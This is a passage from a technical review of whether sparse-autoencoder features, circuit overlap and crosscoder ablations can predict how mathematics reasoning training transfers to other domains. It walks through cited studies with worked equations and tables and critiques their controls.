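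A ranking is still useful for deciding where to add training data. Zhang and colleagues used one this way when they mixed engineering and law examples into LIMO in proportion to their scores. Qwen itself had written the added answers before the training, so they couldn't have taught it much engineering. They probably helped it keep what it already knew, which fits the evidence that models forget less when they train on their own answers. The experiment also covered only two subjects, those with the largest and smallest losses, so any method that ranked engineering above law would have led to adding more engineering.

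### Whether a feature means the same thing in another domain

The score depends on whether features chosen on mathematics problems also appear in engineering or law. This makes sense only if a feature stands for the same thing in every subject. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from the information available.

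They used SAEs with about 131,000 features, at layers 20 and 31 of Google's Gemma 2. Answerability can take very different forms, so they assembled five datasets. SQuAD has questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. IDK has questions in the same style, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions. In the equations dataset, the model might have to calculate *n* × *t* when given a value only for *n*. The last dataset has questions about the age of either a well-known actor or a person with an invented name.

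Heindrich and colleagues searched for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 SQuAD examples, then tried the best ones on the other datasets. At layer 31, the best features were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe trained on the raw activations. Several features also worked well on equations, and a few worked on IDK and on celebrities, but they did badly on BoolQ. The probe did well on equations and badly on celebrities. At layer 20, most results were worse, and the features were of little use on celebrities.

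Searching each of the five datasets directly turned up a feature with an accuracy above 80%, but these weren't the features that the search on SQuAD had found. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Rewording the prompt made little difference, so the features were unreliable on new domains but not under small changes of phrasing.

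This could cause two kinds of error in a transfer forecast. The score will miss a connection if the model checks its work with one feature in mathematics and a different one in law. It will count a connection that isn't there if a mathematics feature is active on engineering questions for some unrelated reason. Adding up 100 features may cancel some of these errors, and the study tested no more than five at a time, for a single concept in one family of models. Its findings are a reason to test each feature in the new domain before relying on it, and the score doesn't include such a test.

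Features can also have misleading labels. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that are much more active on written reasoning than on ordinary text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the top 100 such features and inserted a few words typically associated with each one into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active. Many supposed reasoning features apparently responded to words such as "wait".

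Zhang and colleagues choose their features similarly, by comparing prompts with and without worked solutions. The solutions come from LIMO, and they open with phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem" and end with a boxed answer. Some of the chosen features may respond to this style rather than to the mathematics.

Such features might still predict transfer, because SFT teaches style as well as content. If the model got worse at engineering because its answers became long and rambling or lost the answer format, style features would be the right ones to use. The forecast would then succeed without showing whether mathematics and engineering share a skill.

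The evidence on what the chosen features represent is mixed. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label features by the texts on which they were most active. It classed 93 of the top 100 as mathematical, but it could choose only between mathematics, code and general dialogue. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, allowed seven categories, including one for unrelated trivia. Chopra trained a small Gemma model on school mathematics problems, then examined the features that the main directions of change disturbed most. Of 20 such features in a late layer, five were about code and only three about reasoning. In an early layer, five of ten were about unrelated trivia.

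Chopra's numbers are small, the model had only one billion parameters, and the method for choosing features was different. The share of trivia in the late layer fell from 37% to 15% when Chopra used a larger SAE, so some of the apparent side effects may come from features that combine several concepts. Even so, five features for code in a model trained on word problems are hard to reconcile with the idea that training changes only the skill being trained.

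## Whether tasks that use the same circuits help each other

Two subjects can share features but use them differently. Circuits give a forecaster more information because they also show how the parts of the model connect. In the most direct study of whether tasks that use the same circuits help each other, tasks with more overlap between their circuits tended to harm each other more. If mathematics and engineering depended on the same circuit, training on mathematics would change the circuit that engineering uses, so engineering could get worse, although one might expect it to improve.

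### Finding and comparing circuits

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, a common way to find a circuit. The method treats the model as a graph whose nodes are MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module). Each edge carries one node's output to a later node.

The researcher starts with pairs of inputs, each made up of a clean input that the model can answer and a corrupted version that lacks the information needed to answer. For judging whether a review is positive, the clean input might be "a sometimes tedious film", and the corrupted one would hide the word "tedious". The researcher also picks a measure *L* of how strongly the model's output favors the right answer, usually the logit (raw score) of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

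To measure an edge's importance exactly, the researcher would replace its clean value with its corrupted value and see how much *L* changes. That takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients:

$$\text{score}(e) = \left| (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e} \right|$$

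Suppose an edge carries (1, 2) on the clean input and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, 1). The estimated change in *L* is −0.5 − 1, or −1.5, so the score is 1.5. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs of inputs and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

This first-order estimate assumes that *L* changes linearly with the edge's value. Syed and colleagues found that in a small model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact measurements. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

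Researchers usually measure structural overlap by intersection over union, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 400 edges each and share 160, their intersection over union is 160/640, or 0.25.

Functional overlap asks whether one task's circuit can do another task's work. To measure it, the researcher runs the model on task A, keeps the clean values on the edges of task B's circuit, and gives every other edge its corrupted value. The cross-task faithfulness is

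$$F(A,B) = \frac{L_{B\text{'s circuit}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If *L* is 4 on the clean input, −4 on the corrupted input and 2 with only B's circuit intact, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Swapping the tasks can give a different value, so this measure, unlike intersection over union, could in principle represent one-way transfer.

### More overlap, more harm

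In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B. They used two datasets for each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba). They fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on the others.

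Replacing the values of each dataset's top 400 edges with corrupted ones cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The top edges clearly mattered, although corrupting random edges also did a lot of harm.

Li and colleagues then compared circuit overlap with performance on 24 pairs of datasets, with the two datasets in each pair covering different tasks. Training on the first dataset generally lowered the score on the second, and they report that in all four models the drop was larger where the circuits overlapped more.

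The published figures only partly support a link between circuit overlap and lost performance. If every change listed for these task pairs is a drop in performance, the rank correlation between overlap and the size of the drop is 0.61 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.44 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.02 for GPT-2 Small and −0.21 for Llama-2-7B. For Llama-3.2-1B, a simpler predictor than overlap works better, which is whether the model was trained on sentiment. All eight pairs with sentiment training lost more than 50%, and all the others lost less than 30%. A model trained to answer with a single label may stop writing translations regardless of which circuits the tasks share.

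The same amount of overlap can also accompany a gain. Some pairs in the table are datasets for the same task, which Li and colleagues list separately. Changes are relative to the score before training.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Shared edges | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | SQuAD (questions) | CoQA (questions) | 35.5% | +41% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | SST-2 (sentiment) | SQuAD (questions) | 36.3% | −72% |
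| Llama-3.2-1B | SQuAD (questions) | CoQA (questions) | 30.8% | +198% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SQuAD (questions) | KDE4 (translation) | 30.5% | −7% |
| Llama-2-7B | SST-2 (sentiment) | Yelp (sentiment) | 8.0% | +89% |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD (questions) | Tatoeba (translation) | 3.5% | −88% |

Whether the two datasets had the same task would have been enough to predict which of these scores would rise, but the overlap alone would not.

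To test whether the shared components caused the harm, Li and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned the rest of the model. This recovered part of the loss. In nine combinations of model and tasks, the second task's score was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than a correlation, but freezing any large part of a model might limit forgetting. They don't report a comparison with freezing other components, or how well the partly frozen models learned the first task.

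They also found that the layers that changed most in training were often not the ones that mattered most. The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were more spread out and activations changed most near the end of the network. This is another reason to doubt forecasts based on how much a model changes, since much of the change may be in layers that matter little to the task.

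None of the tasks was a reasoning task, and the main comparison covered only dissimilar tasks. The harm from translation to sentiment is therefore weak evidence about whether mathematics will help engineering. Li and colleagues also found the circuits in models they had already fine-tuned. To predict transfer before training, a forecaster would have to find them in the base model.

### Why overlap doesn't give the direction

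The gradient formula from the discussion of rival forecasts shows why tasks with the same circuit overlap can either help or harm each other. A small training step on task A changes the parameters by −η*g*<sub>A</sub>, where η is the learning rate, so task B's loss changes by about −η⟨*g*<sub>A</sub>, *g*<sub>B</sub>⟩.

Suppose the model has two components with one parameter each, the learning rate is 0.1, and *g*<sub>A</sub> is (2, 1). If *g*<sub>B</sub> is (1, 1), the inner product is 2 + 1 = 3, so task B's loss falls by 0.3. If *g*<sub>B</sub> is (1, −3), the inner product is 2 − 3 = −1, so the loss rises by 0.1. The overlap is complete in both cases because both tasks use both components, but training on task A helps task B in the first case and hurts it in the second.

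Like the SAE-based score, overlap may indicate the size of the effect but not its direction. If task B's loss doesn't depend on any parameter that training on A changes, the inner product is zero and training on A can neither help nor hurt B. Keeping the signs of the edge scores wouldn't reveal the direction, because they show whether an edge helps the task now, not which way training will change it.

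*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes reducing forgetting by training a network so that tasks share parameters where their gradients agree and use separate ones where the gradients conflict.

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found evidence that direction matters in reasoning training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with RL on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score reached 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing.

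Of all the pairs, mathematics and question answering shared the most active neurons, with an intersection over union of 0.515. Yet code and mathematics also shared many, and training on code helped mathematics. The two pairs differed in how training changed the neurons that both domains altered. The changes from code and mathematics pointed in similar directions throughout the network, while those from mathematics and question answering conflicted in layers 3 to 6 but agreed in layers 14 to 21. To predict transfer from this mixed pattern, a forecaster would have to know how much each layer matters, and measuring the pattern requires models already trained on both domains.

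The gradients of the whole model would have missed the conflict. When Ding and colleagues trained on all four domains at once, the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero. They give a more complete formula, in which δ is the total change in the parameters and *H* is the average curvature of the loss along the way:

$$\Delta L = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

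The second term matters when the model has just finished training on a domain. The gradient on that domain may be close to zero, so the first term almost vanishes. If the curvature in some direction is 20, moving 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by ½ × 20 × 0.1², or 0.1, and moving the opposite way raises it by the same amount. Overlap could then be a sign of harm, because any change to the sensitive parts makes the model worse on that domain.

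An experiment by Ding and colleagues fits this account. They undid part of the question-answering update in places where both domains were active and their changes conflicted. Reversing 9.8% of the update recovered 57.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy, with little change in question answering.

The training method may matter too. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues mathematically that the inner products between different tasks' gradients are much larger in SFT than in RL. If so, Li and colleagues' results, which all come from supervised training, may not apply to RL.

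### Whether overlap is specific enough to predict anything

Predicting even the size of an effect from circuits requires that they differ between tasks for reasons other than chance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They extracted one set of circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, and another made of individual MLP neurons.

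The larger components were consistent from one example to the next. In the typical case, 88.6% of an example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the task's examples. But these circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit.

Neurons showed the reverse pattern. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced performance on that task by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit, but only 3.9% of the neurons in an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

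Circuit overlap gives a forecaster little help in telling which tasks will transfer, because circuits of large components overlap for almost any two tasks and neuron circuits overlap for almost none. The one clear exception among the neuron circuits was the easy and hard versions of the same science test, which are obviously similar without interpretability. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

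The shared components may be ones that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were whole MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. A high overlap between the circuits for mathematics and law might reflect components like these rather than a common way of reasoning.

The attribution method can also affect which components are in a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and another method produced component circuits for the same task with an intersection over union of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Before comparing circuits for mathematics and engineering, a forecaster should check how well different methods agree on the circuit for mathematics.

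A task may not have a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or content of four simple tasks, then tested whether the circuit for one version explained the model's behaviour on another about as well as that other version's own circuit. This held in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

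For example, one task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Structural overlap differed little between these outcomes. The median intersection over union was 0.54 for pairs that passed both ways, 0.55 for those that passed one way and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. The test measured how well circuits explain a model, not the effects of training. Still, if overlap doesn't show whether one version's circuit works on another, it is unlikely to predict transfer between whole subjects.

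Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can score well on faithfulness while combining unrelated mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the boxes circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit for "engineering", which includes recalling facts, choosing formulas and calculating, could easily be a similar mixture. It might overlap with the mathematics circuit only in the calculation, while the training causes losses elsewhere.

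### Whether similar circuits do similar work

Functional overlap seems more useful for forecasting than structural overlap, and the two don't always match. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten language and arithmetic tasks in five models. Most pairs had little structural overlap, while cross-task faithfulness varied more clearly with the type of task. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words had similar circuits by both measures, but the circuits for arithmetic and grammar were mostly separate.

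The table shows how well some of Qwen3-8B's circuits worked on other tasks. "Order of operations" means identifying which part of an expression to calculate first.

| Circuit found on | Arithmetic | Word problems | Order of operations | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Order of operations | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
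| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 1.13 |

The word-problem circuit supports arithmetic as well as arithmetic's own circuit does, as one would hope. But the arithmetic circuit scores only 0.36 on the order of operations (third column), barely more than the circuit for matching verbs to their subjects, even though someone doing arithmetic by hand has to know the order of operations.

Part of this similarity comes from scoring only the first token of the answer. When Kisako and colleagues scored whole answers, most of the language circuits did worse on order-of-operations problems. The arithmetic result may be real, since the model may not work through an expression step by step as a person would.

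Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few edges may be important for several tasks. Counting edges would give those few too little weight, so low structural overlap doesn't prove that two tasks are independent.

Related tasks can also look separate because their extracted circuits differ by chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits for subject–verb agreement from several groups of inputs. Circuits from different groups had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated samples of the same group. Edges found only in one group's circuits still worked on the other groups' inputs, with 94% to 99% of the efficiency of the core that the groups shared.

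In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) give the clearest evidence that a model can represent tasks in similar ways but use mostly different neurons to perform them. They studied tasks that involve counting around a cycle, such as finding the day two days after Wednesday or the month two months after March. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represented the items in each of seven cycles roughly as points on a circle, but the circuits for different cycles shared few neurons, with a median intersection over union of 0.122.

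Desai and Pendharkar switched off one task's circuit while the model worked on another task, then filled those neurons with activations recorded on the first task. For example, they could use activations from a question about weekdays to repair an answer about months. On a scale where 1 is complete repair, activations from a question with the same shift, such as two steps forward, scored 0.651 higher than activations from a question with a different shift.

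The repair depended on whether the two questions called for the same operation. A finer measure of similarity between the circuits' operations had a rank correlation of only 0.031 with the strength of the repair, and it wasn't reliably better than neuron overlap. Similarly, Goudarzi and colleagues found that sharing a solution method mattered more than sharing a topic. In both cases, a person could have got the useful information by reading the problems. The repair also involved no training, so although it shows that one task can use another's computation, it doesn't show that practising one would improve the other.

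### Choosing training problems by circuit activity

If problems that activate a reasoning circuit more strongly were better for training, developers could choose the problems that activate it most. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with RL on mathematics.

They looked for attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B that mattered more for hard problems than for easy ones. They zeroed each of the model's 784 heads in turn and measured how much the loss rose on olympiad-style problems and on one-step arithmetic. Each head's score was the increase on olympiad-style problems minus half the increase on arithmetic. They call the resulting 46 heads reasoning-sensitive, but do not claim that these heads form a verified circuit.

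For each of 17,186 training problems, they recorded each head's peak activity, averaged it over the 46 heads and corrected for the problem's length. They then trained separate models on the 10% of problems with the highest activity, the 10% with the lowest, and a random 10%. The table shows the average difference from random selection over five runs, in points.

| Test | Highest activity | Lowest activity |
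|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Minerva (university science) | +1.2 | +2.9 |
| OlympiadBench (competition) | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition) | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| AIME 2024 (hard competition) | +0.1 | −1.6 |

Problems that used the heads least gave the largest gains on three of the five tests. But much of this advantage comes from one unusually good run, and without that run the three gains shrink to about 1.0, 1.8 and 1.0 points. Among a collection of olympiad questions, choosing problems by how active the heads were made no detectable difference.

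The particular heads may not matter much either. When Chen and colleagues selected the problems with the highest activity in 46 random heads from outside the set, models trained on those problems averaged 85.7% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 85.8% from the lowest-activity problems. Selecting with random heads worked less well on Minerva and OlympiadBench, but its results varied considerably and came from only three runs.

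The result was reversed for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 65.4% on MATH-500 after training on high-activity problems and 62.4% after training on low-activity ones, though again a single run produced most of the lead. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small model rarely solved the low-activity problems, which would leave RL with little to reward, while the larger model could learn something new from them. If they are right, predicting transfer would require knowing how often the model solves the problems as well as which circuits it uses. Chen and colleagues tested no models between these two sizes and trained only on mathematics.

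## Ablating features across domains as evidence of a shared skill

Ablation is a more direct test of a shared skill than counting the components two tasks have in common, because a count doesn't show whether those components produce the gains from training. If training on mathematics improves engineering because both subjects use the same skill, removing the features that carry that skill should undo the improvement in both.

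### What the test requires

Suppose a researcher finds a set of features *F* in the source domain, then zeroes it in both the base model and the trained model. The part of the transfer gain that disappears is

$$L(F) = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}}^{-F} - S_{\text{before}}^{-F})$$

where the superscript −*F* marks scores with the features zeroed. For example, training on mathematics might raise an engineering score from 50% to 60%. If zeroing *F* lowers the trained model to 53% and the base model to 49%, the gain shrinks from 10 points to 4, so *L* is 6. If zeroing *F* costs both models seven points, the features matter for engineering but don't account for the gain, and *L* is zero.

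The features carry a shared skill if removing them reduces the gain in both mathematics and the held-out domain, does so clearly more than removing matched random features does, and doesn't harm the model's general performance.

A matched set has the same number of features as the selected set, and its features are active about as often and as strongly. Activity matters because zeroing a feature that is rarely active does nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), the researchers compared the selected features with 20 matched sets for each of several tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. On one task, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing a matched set left it at 93.6% on average.

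General damage is harder to rule out, because some abilities break much more easily than others. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing almost any group of components reduced the score on the GSM8K mathematics test to zero, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, mostly fell by less than 6%. A collapse in mathematics alongside a steady TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence that an ablation damaged only a mathematical skill. The control tasks need to be about as fragile as the task under study.

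### How SFT and RL change the features

The study by Shi and colleagues comes closest to applying this test to reasoning training. Their SFT and RL models learned from Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. They trained the crosscoder that compares these models with the base on the middle layer, using text that was half reasoning and half general writing. For each feature, a Model Attribution Score gives each model's share of the decoder weights. The RL model's share is

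$$\text{MAS}_R = \frac{\|W_R\|_1}{\|W_O\|_1 + \|W_S\|_1 + \|W_R\|_1}$$

where *W* stands for the feature's decoder weights in the base (*O*), SFT (*S*) and RL (*R*) models, and the bars mean the sum of their absolute values. If these sums are 1, 1 and 3, the RL model's score is 0.6. A feature that all three models share equally scores one third for each.

SFT produced many features found mostly in the SFT model, while RL produced far fewer of its own. Crosscoders trained on pairs of models gave the same result and showed that the SFT model had lost some of the base model's features. Shi and colleagues infer that RL mostly adjusts what the base model already has.

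Counts of model-specific features need some caution, because a new feature is not necessarily a new skill. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and to mix several concepts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also gives a different account of SFT, in which it improves reasoning by repurposing features that the base model already had. Blocking changes to those shared features during training eliminated the gains, while blocking changes to features found only in the base model preserved them.

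Shi and colleagues also tracked how the features changed during training. They saved each model at five checkpoints, trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. The SFT lists changed little from an early stage. The RL lists had almost nothing in common from one checkpoint to the next until near the end, which they interpret as RL continually reorganising the model's features.

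Noise could produce the same pattern. Since RL creates few strongly specific features, small differences decide which ones rank in the top 50, and retraining the crosscoder could easily reorder them. Shi and colleagues warn that the same feature number may refer to different features in different crosscoders, but they don't explain how they matched features between checkpoints.

### Zeroing and amplifying the common features

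Shi and colleagues chose which features to ablate by how much RL increased their activity, without using the attribution score. For each of the five non-mathematical tests, they measured activity at the final token, averaged the increase over the newly solved questions, and kept the features whose average increase was more than 20% of the largest. The five lists overlapped heavily. They ablated the features that appeared on all five, which numbered 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

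They then zeroed these features in the RL model and set them to a high fixed value in the base model. They also tried both interventions on two tests they hadn't used to choose the features, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (everyday physical knowledge). In the table, "gain" is the change in overall test score, in points, from the base model to the RL model. The other columns cover only the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. "Zeroed" is the percentage of these that the RL model got wrong after its features were zeroed, and "amplified" is the percentage that the base model got right after its features were set high.

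| Test | 4B gain | 4B zeroed | 4B amplified | 7B gain | 7B zeroed | 7B amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | +3.6 | −46.2 | +36.3 | +4.4 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | +30.4 | −43.9 | +36.0 | −1.5 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | +1.0 | −21.2 | +21.2 | +2.4 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ (science) | +11.0 | −14.0 | +38.0 | +3.8 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | +3.3 | −33.3 | +33.3 | +0.6 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
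| LogiQA | not given | −24.5 | +23.3 | not given | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | not given | −17.6 | +28.2 | not given | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a small set of features controls how RL's benefits generalise across tasks. The results on LogiQA and PIQA are the best evidence for this, because the features were identified using other tests.

### Why almost any disturbance would give these signs

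The test uses only questions that the RL model answers correctly and the base model answers incorrectly, so zeroing features can only lower the RL model's score from 100%, and amplifying them can only raise the base model's from 0%. The models may also have been close to choosing a different answer on many of these questions, in which case any small intervention could change it.

Random guessing is a rough benchmark. LogiQA has four options per question, so guessing would get about 25% of these questions right. With the features amplified, the base models scored 23.3% and 24.0%. PIQA has two options, so guessing would get about 50%, but the base models scored only 28.2% and 32.9%. On both new tests, they did no better than if the intervention had made them guess. Some results on the original tests are well above chance, notably 55.6% on SciQ, where guessing would get 25%.

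The zeroing results can't be due to guessing alone, since the RL models would have missed about 75% of these questions on LogiQA and 50% on PIQA by guessing. But without the features, the RL models still answered most of the questions correctly, about three quarters on LogiQA and more than 80% on PIQA.

Shi and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is zeroing random features. They also don't report how zeroing their chosen features affects performance on mathematics, or on questions that both models originally got right, so general damage to the model remains a possible explanation. They don't give the number of questions behind each percentage either. The two OpenBookQA figures for Qwen2.5-7B would fit 7 and 4 questions out of 32, so some results may rest on very few questions.

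The heavy overlap between tests has a similar problem. If RL makes a feature more active on nearly every question, that feature will appear on all five lists whether or not it helps the model answer. A comparison with questions where RL made no difference would have exposed such features.

In a related experiment that did include a random control, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics with RL (*Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*). The features most specific to the RL version reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from different random starts. But in a paired test with a sample of 100, ablating these features did no detectably greater harm than ablating random features of similar strength. This doesn't refute Shi and colleagues, who chose features by their activity on newly solved questions, and a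 sample of 100 could miss a modest effect. Still, a feature can be reliably specific to an RL model without evidence that it contributes to the model's performance.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports that passing a base model's activations through a crosscoder trained on both the base and RL models, without amplifying any feature, improved the model's use of software tools by 6.8 points. An experimenter who amplifies a feature through a crosscoder should therefore compare the result with an unamplified pass.

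*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a fairer amplification test. The researchers added learned vectors to the activations of two base models and measured how much this closed the accuracy gap with the models' RL versions on two mathematics tests. They scored every problem in each test, so the result could be negative. The learned vectors closed about 77% of the gap for both models. Random vectors of the same length made the base models worse, by 28% of the gap for the small model and 13% for the large one.

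### Mattering on a task and predicting its gain

Even with perfect controls, showing that features matter on LogiQA would not show how much the LogiQA score will improve. Across the five tests with published scores, the rank correlation between the percentage of questions lost through zeroing and the gain in score is only 0.2 for Qwen3-4B and 0 for Qwen2.5-7B. For amplification, the correlations are 0.7 and −0.3. Five tests are too few to estimate a correlation well, but these results show no consistent relationship.

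The gain from training is the number of questions the model newly gets right minus the number it newly gets wrong, but the ablation experiment tests only the first group. On CommonsenseQA the second group was larger, so RL training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1.5 points. Zeroing the supposed generalisation features still made the RL model fail 24.4% of the questions it had newly got right.

All seven tests are also multiple choice, a similarity that has little to do with reasoning. Qwen3-4B started at 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, so it was effectively guessing before RL raised its score to 50.5%. Some of the common features may help a model choose among listed options. To show that these features carry a reasoning skill, researchers would have to find them in mathematics and then ablate them on tasks with another format, such as writing code.

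### From mathematics to code

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, do start from mathematics. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), looks for the neurons or SAE features that most affect whether a whole solution turns out correct. As in GRPO, each attempt at a problem gets an advantage *A*, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. The score of component *i* is

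$$\text{IPG}_i = \sum_t (h_{t,i} - h'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[A\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\right] d\alpha$$

Here *h* is the component's activation at token *t*, *h*′ is a baseline value (usually zero), and π(*a*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability of the token the model wrote. The integral averages the gradient as α moves the activation from the baseline to its real value.

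Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at one token, the average gradient is 0.3 and the attempt's advantage is 1. That token adds 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6 to the neuron's score. If the attempt had an advantage of −1, the token would subtract 0.6. The highest scores go to components that make tokens in good attempts more likely and tokens in bad attempts less likely.

In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, zeroing the top features cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while zeroing random features cut it only to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, zeroing the top features lowered the score only from 12.1 to 10.8, and zeroing random features lowered it slightly more. Shi and colleagues' experiment lacked this kind of control, though the AlpacaEval score started so low that it had little room to fall.

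In their cross-domain experiments, Li and colleagues amplify the components but don't repeat the ablation. Amplifying neurons found on MATH-500 raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 11.6% to 21.3%. Three other ways of choosing what to amplify gave scores between 12.8% and 15.2%, but the comparison doesn't include random neurons.

The commonsense experiment used neurons found on HumanEval rather than on mathematics, and raised the CommonsenseQA score from 21.1% to 22.7%. Both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing. The programming result is therefore the only evidence here that components found in mathematics help in a distant domain.

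The results within mathematics show why every amplification experiment should include random neurons as a control. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, amplifying random neurons raised accuracy from 10.0% to 16.7%. Amplifying the most active neurons raised it to 20.0%, the same as IPG.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the important neurons for different tests overlap. They used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared neurons divided by the total size of the two sets. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for random sets. Even the lowest overlap they single out, between school mathematics and the science test GPQA, is well above the range for random sets, so different kinds of question seem to rely on many of the same neurons.

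A high IPG score only estimates what ablation would do. Li and colleagues tested these estimates by zeroing random groups of neurons and measuring which groups reduced performance most. About 30% of the top neurons in this direct test were also on IPG's list. That is much better than the 6% for random selection, but still low enough that a forecaster should run the ablation rather than rely on attribution. The main experiments also involve no training, so they can show that mathematics and programming share components in a finished model, but not that training on mathematics would improve programming.

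### Features that respond to reasoning words

Any method that finds features in written reasoning risks finding features for the way reasoning is written. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used such words deliberately. They compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with ordinary solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words that mark hesitation, second thoughts or a change of approach. Their ReasonScore then rates the features of an SAE trained on a smaller model that had learned from R1:

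$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = p_i H_i^{0.7} - q_i$$

Here *p* is the feature's share of all feature activity within a few tokens of the ten words, and *q* is its share everywhere else. *H* ranges from 0, for a feature that responds to only one of the words, to 1, for one that responds to all ten equally.

The factor *H* penalises a feature that tracks a single word but not one that tracks the whole list, so a simple detector of hesitant phrasing could score highly.

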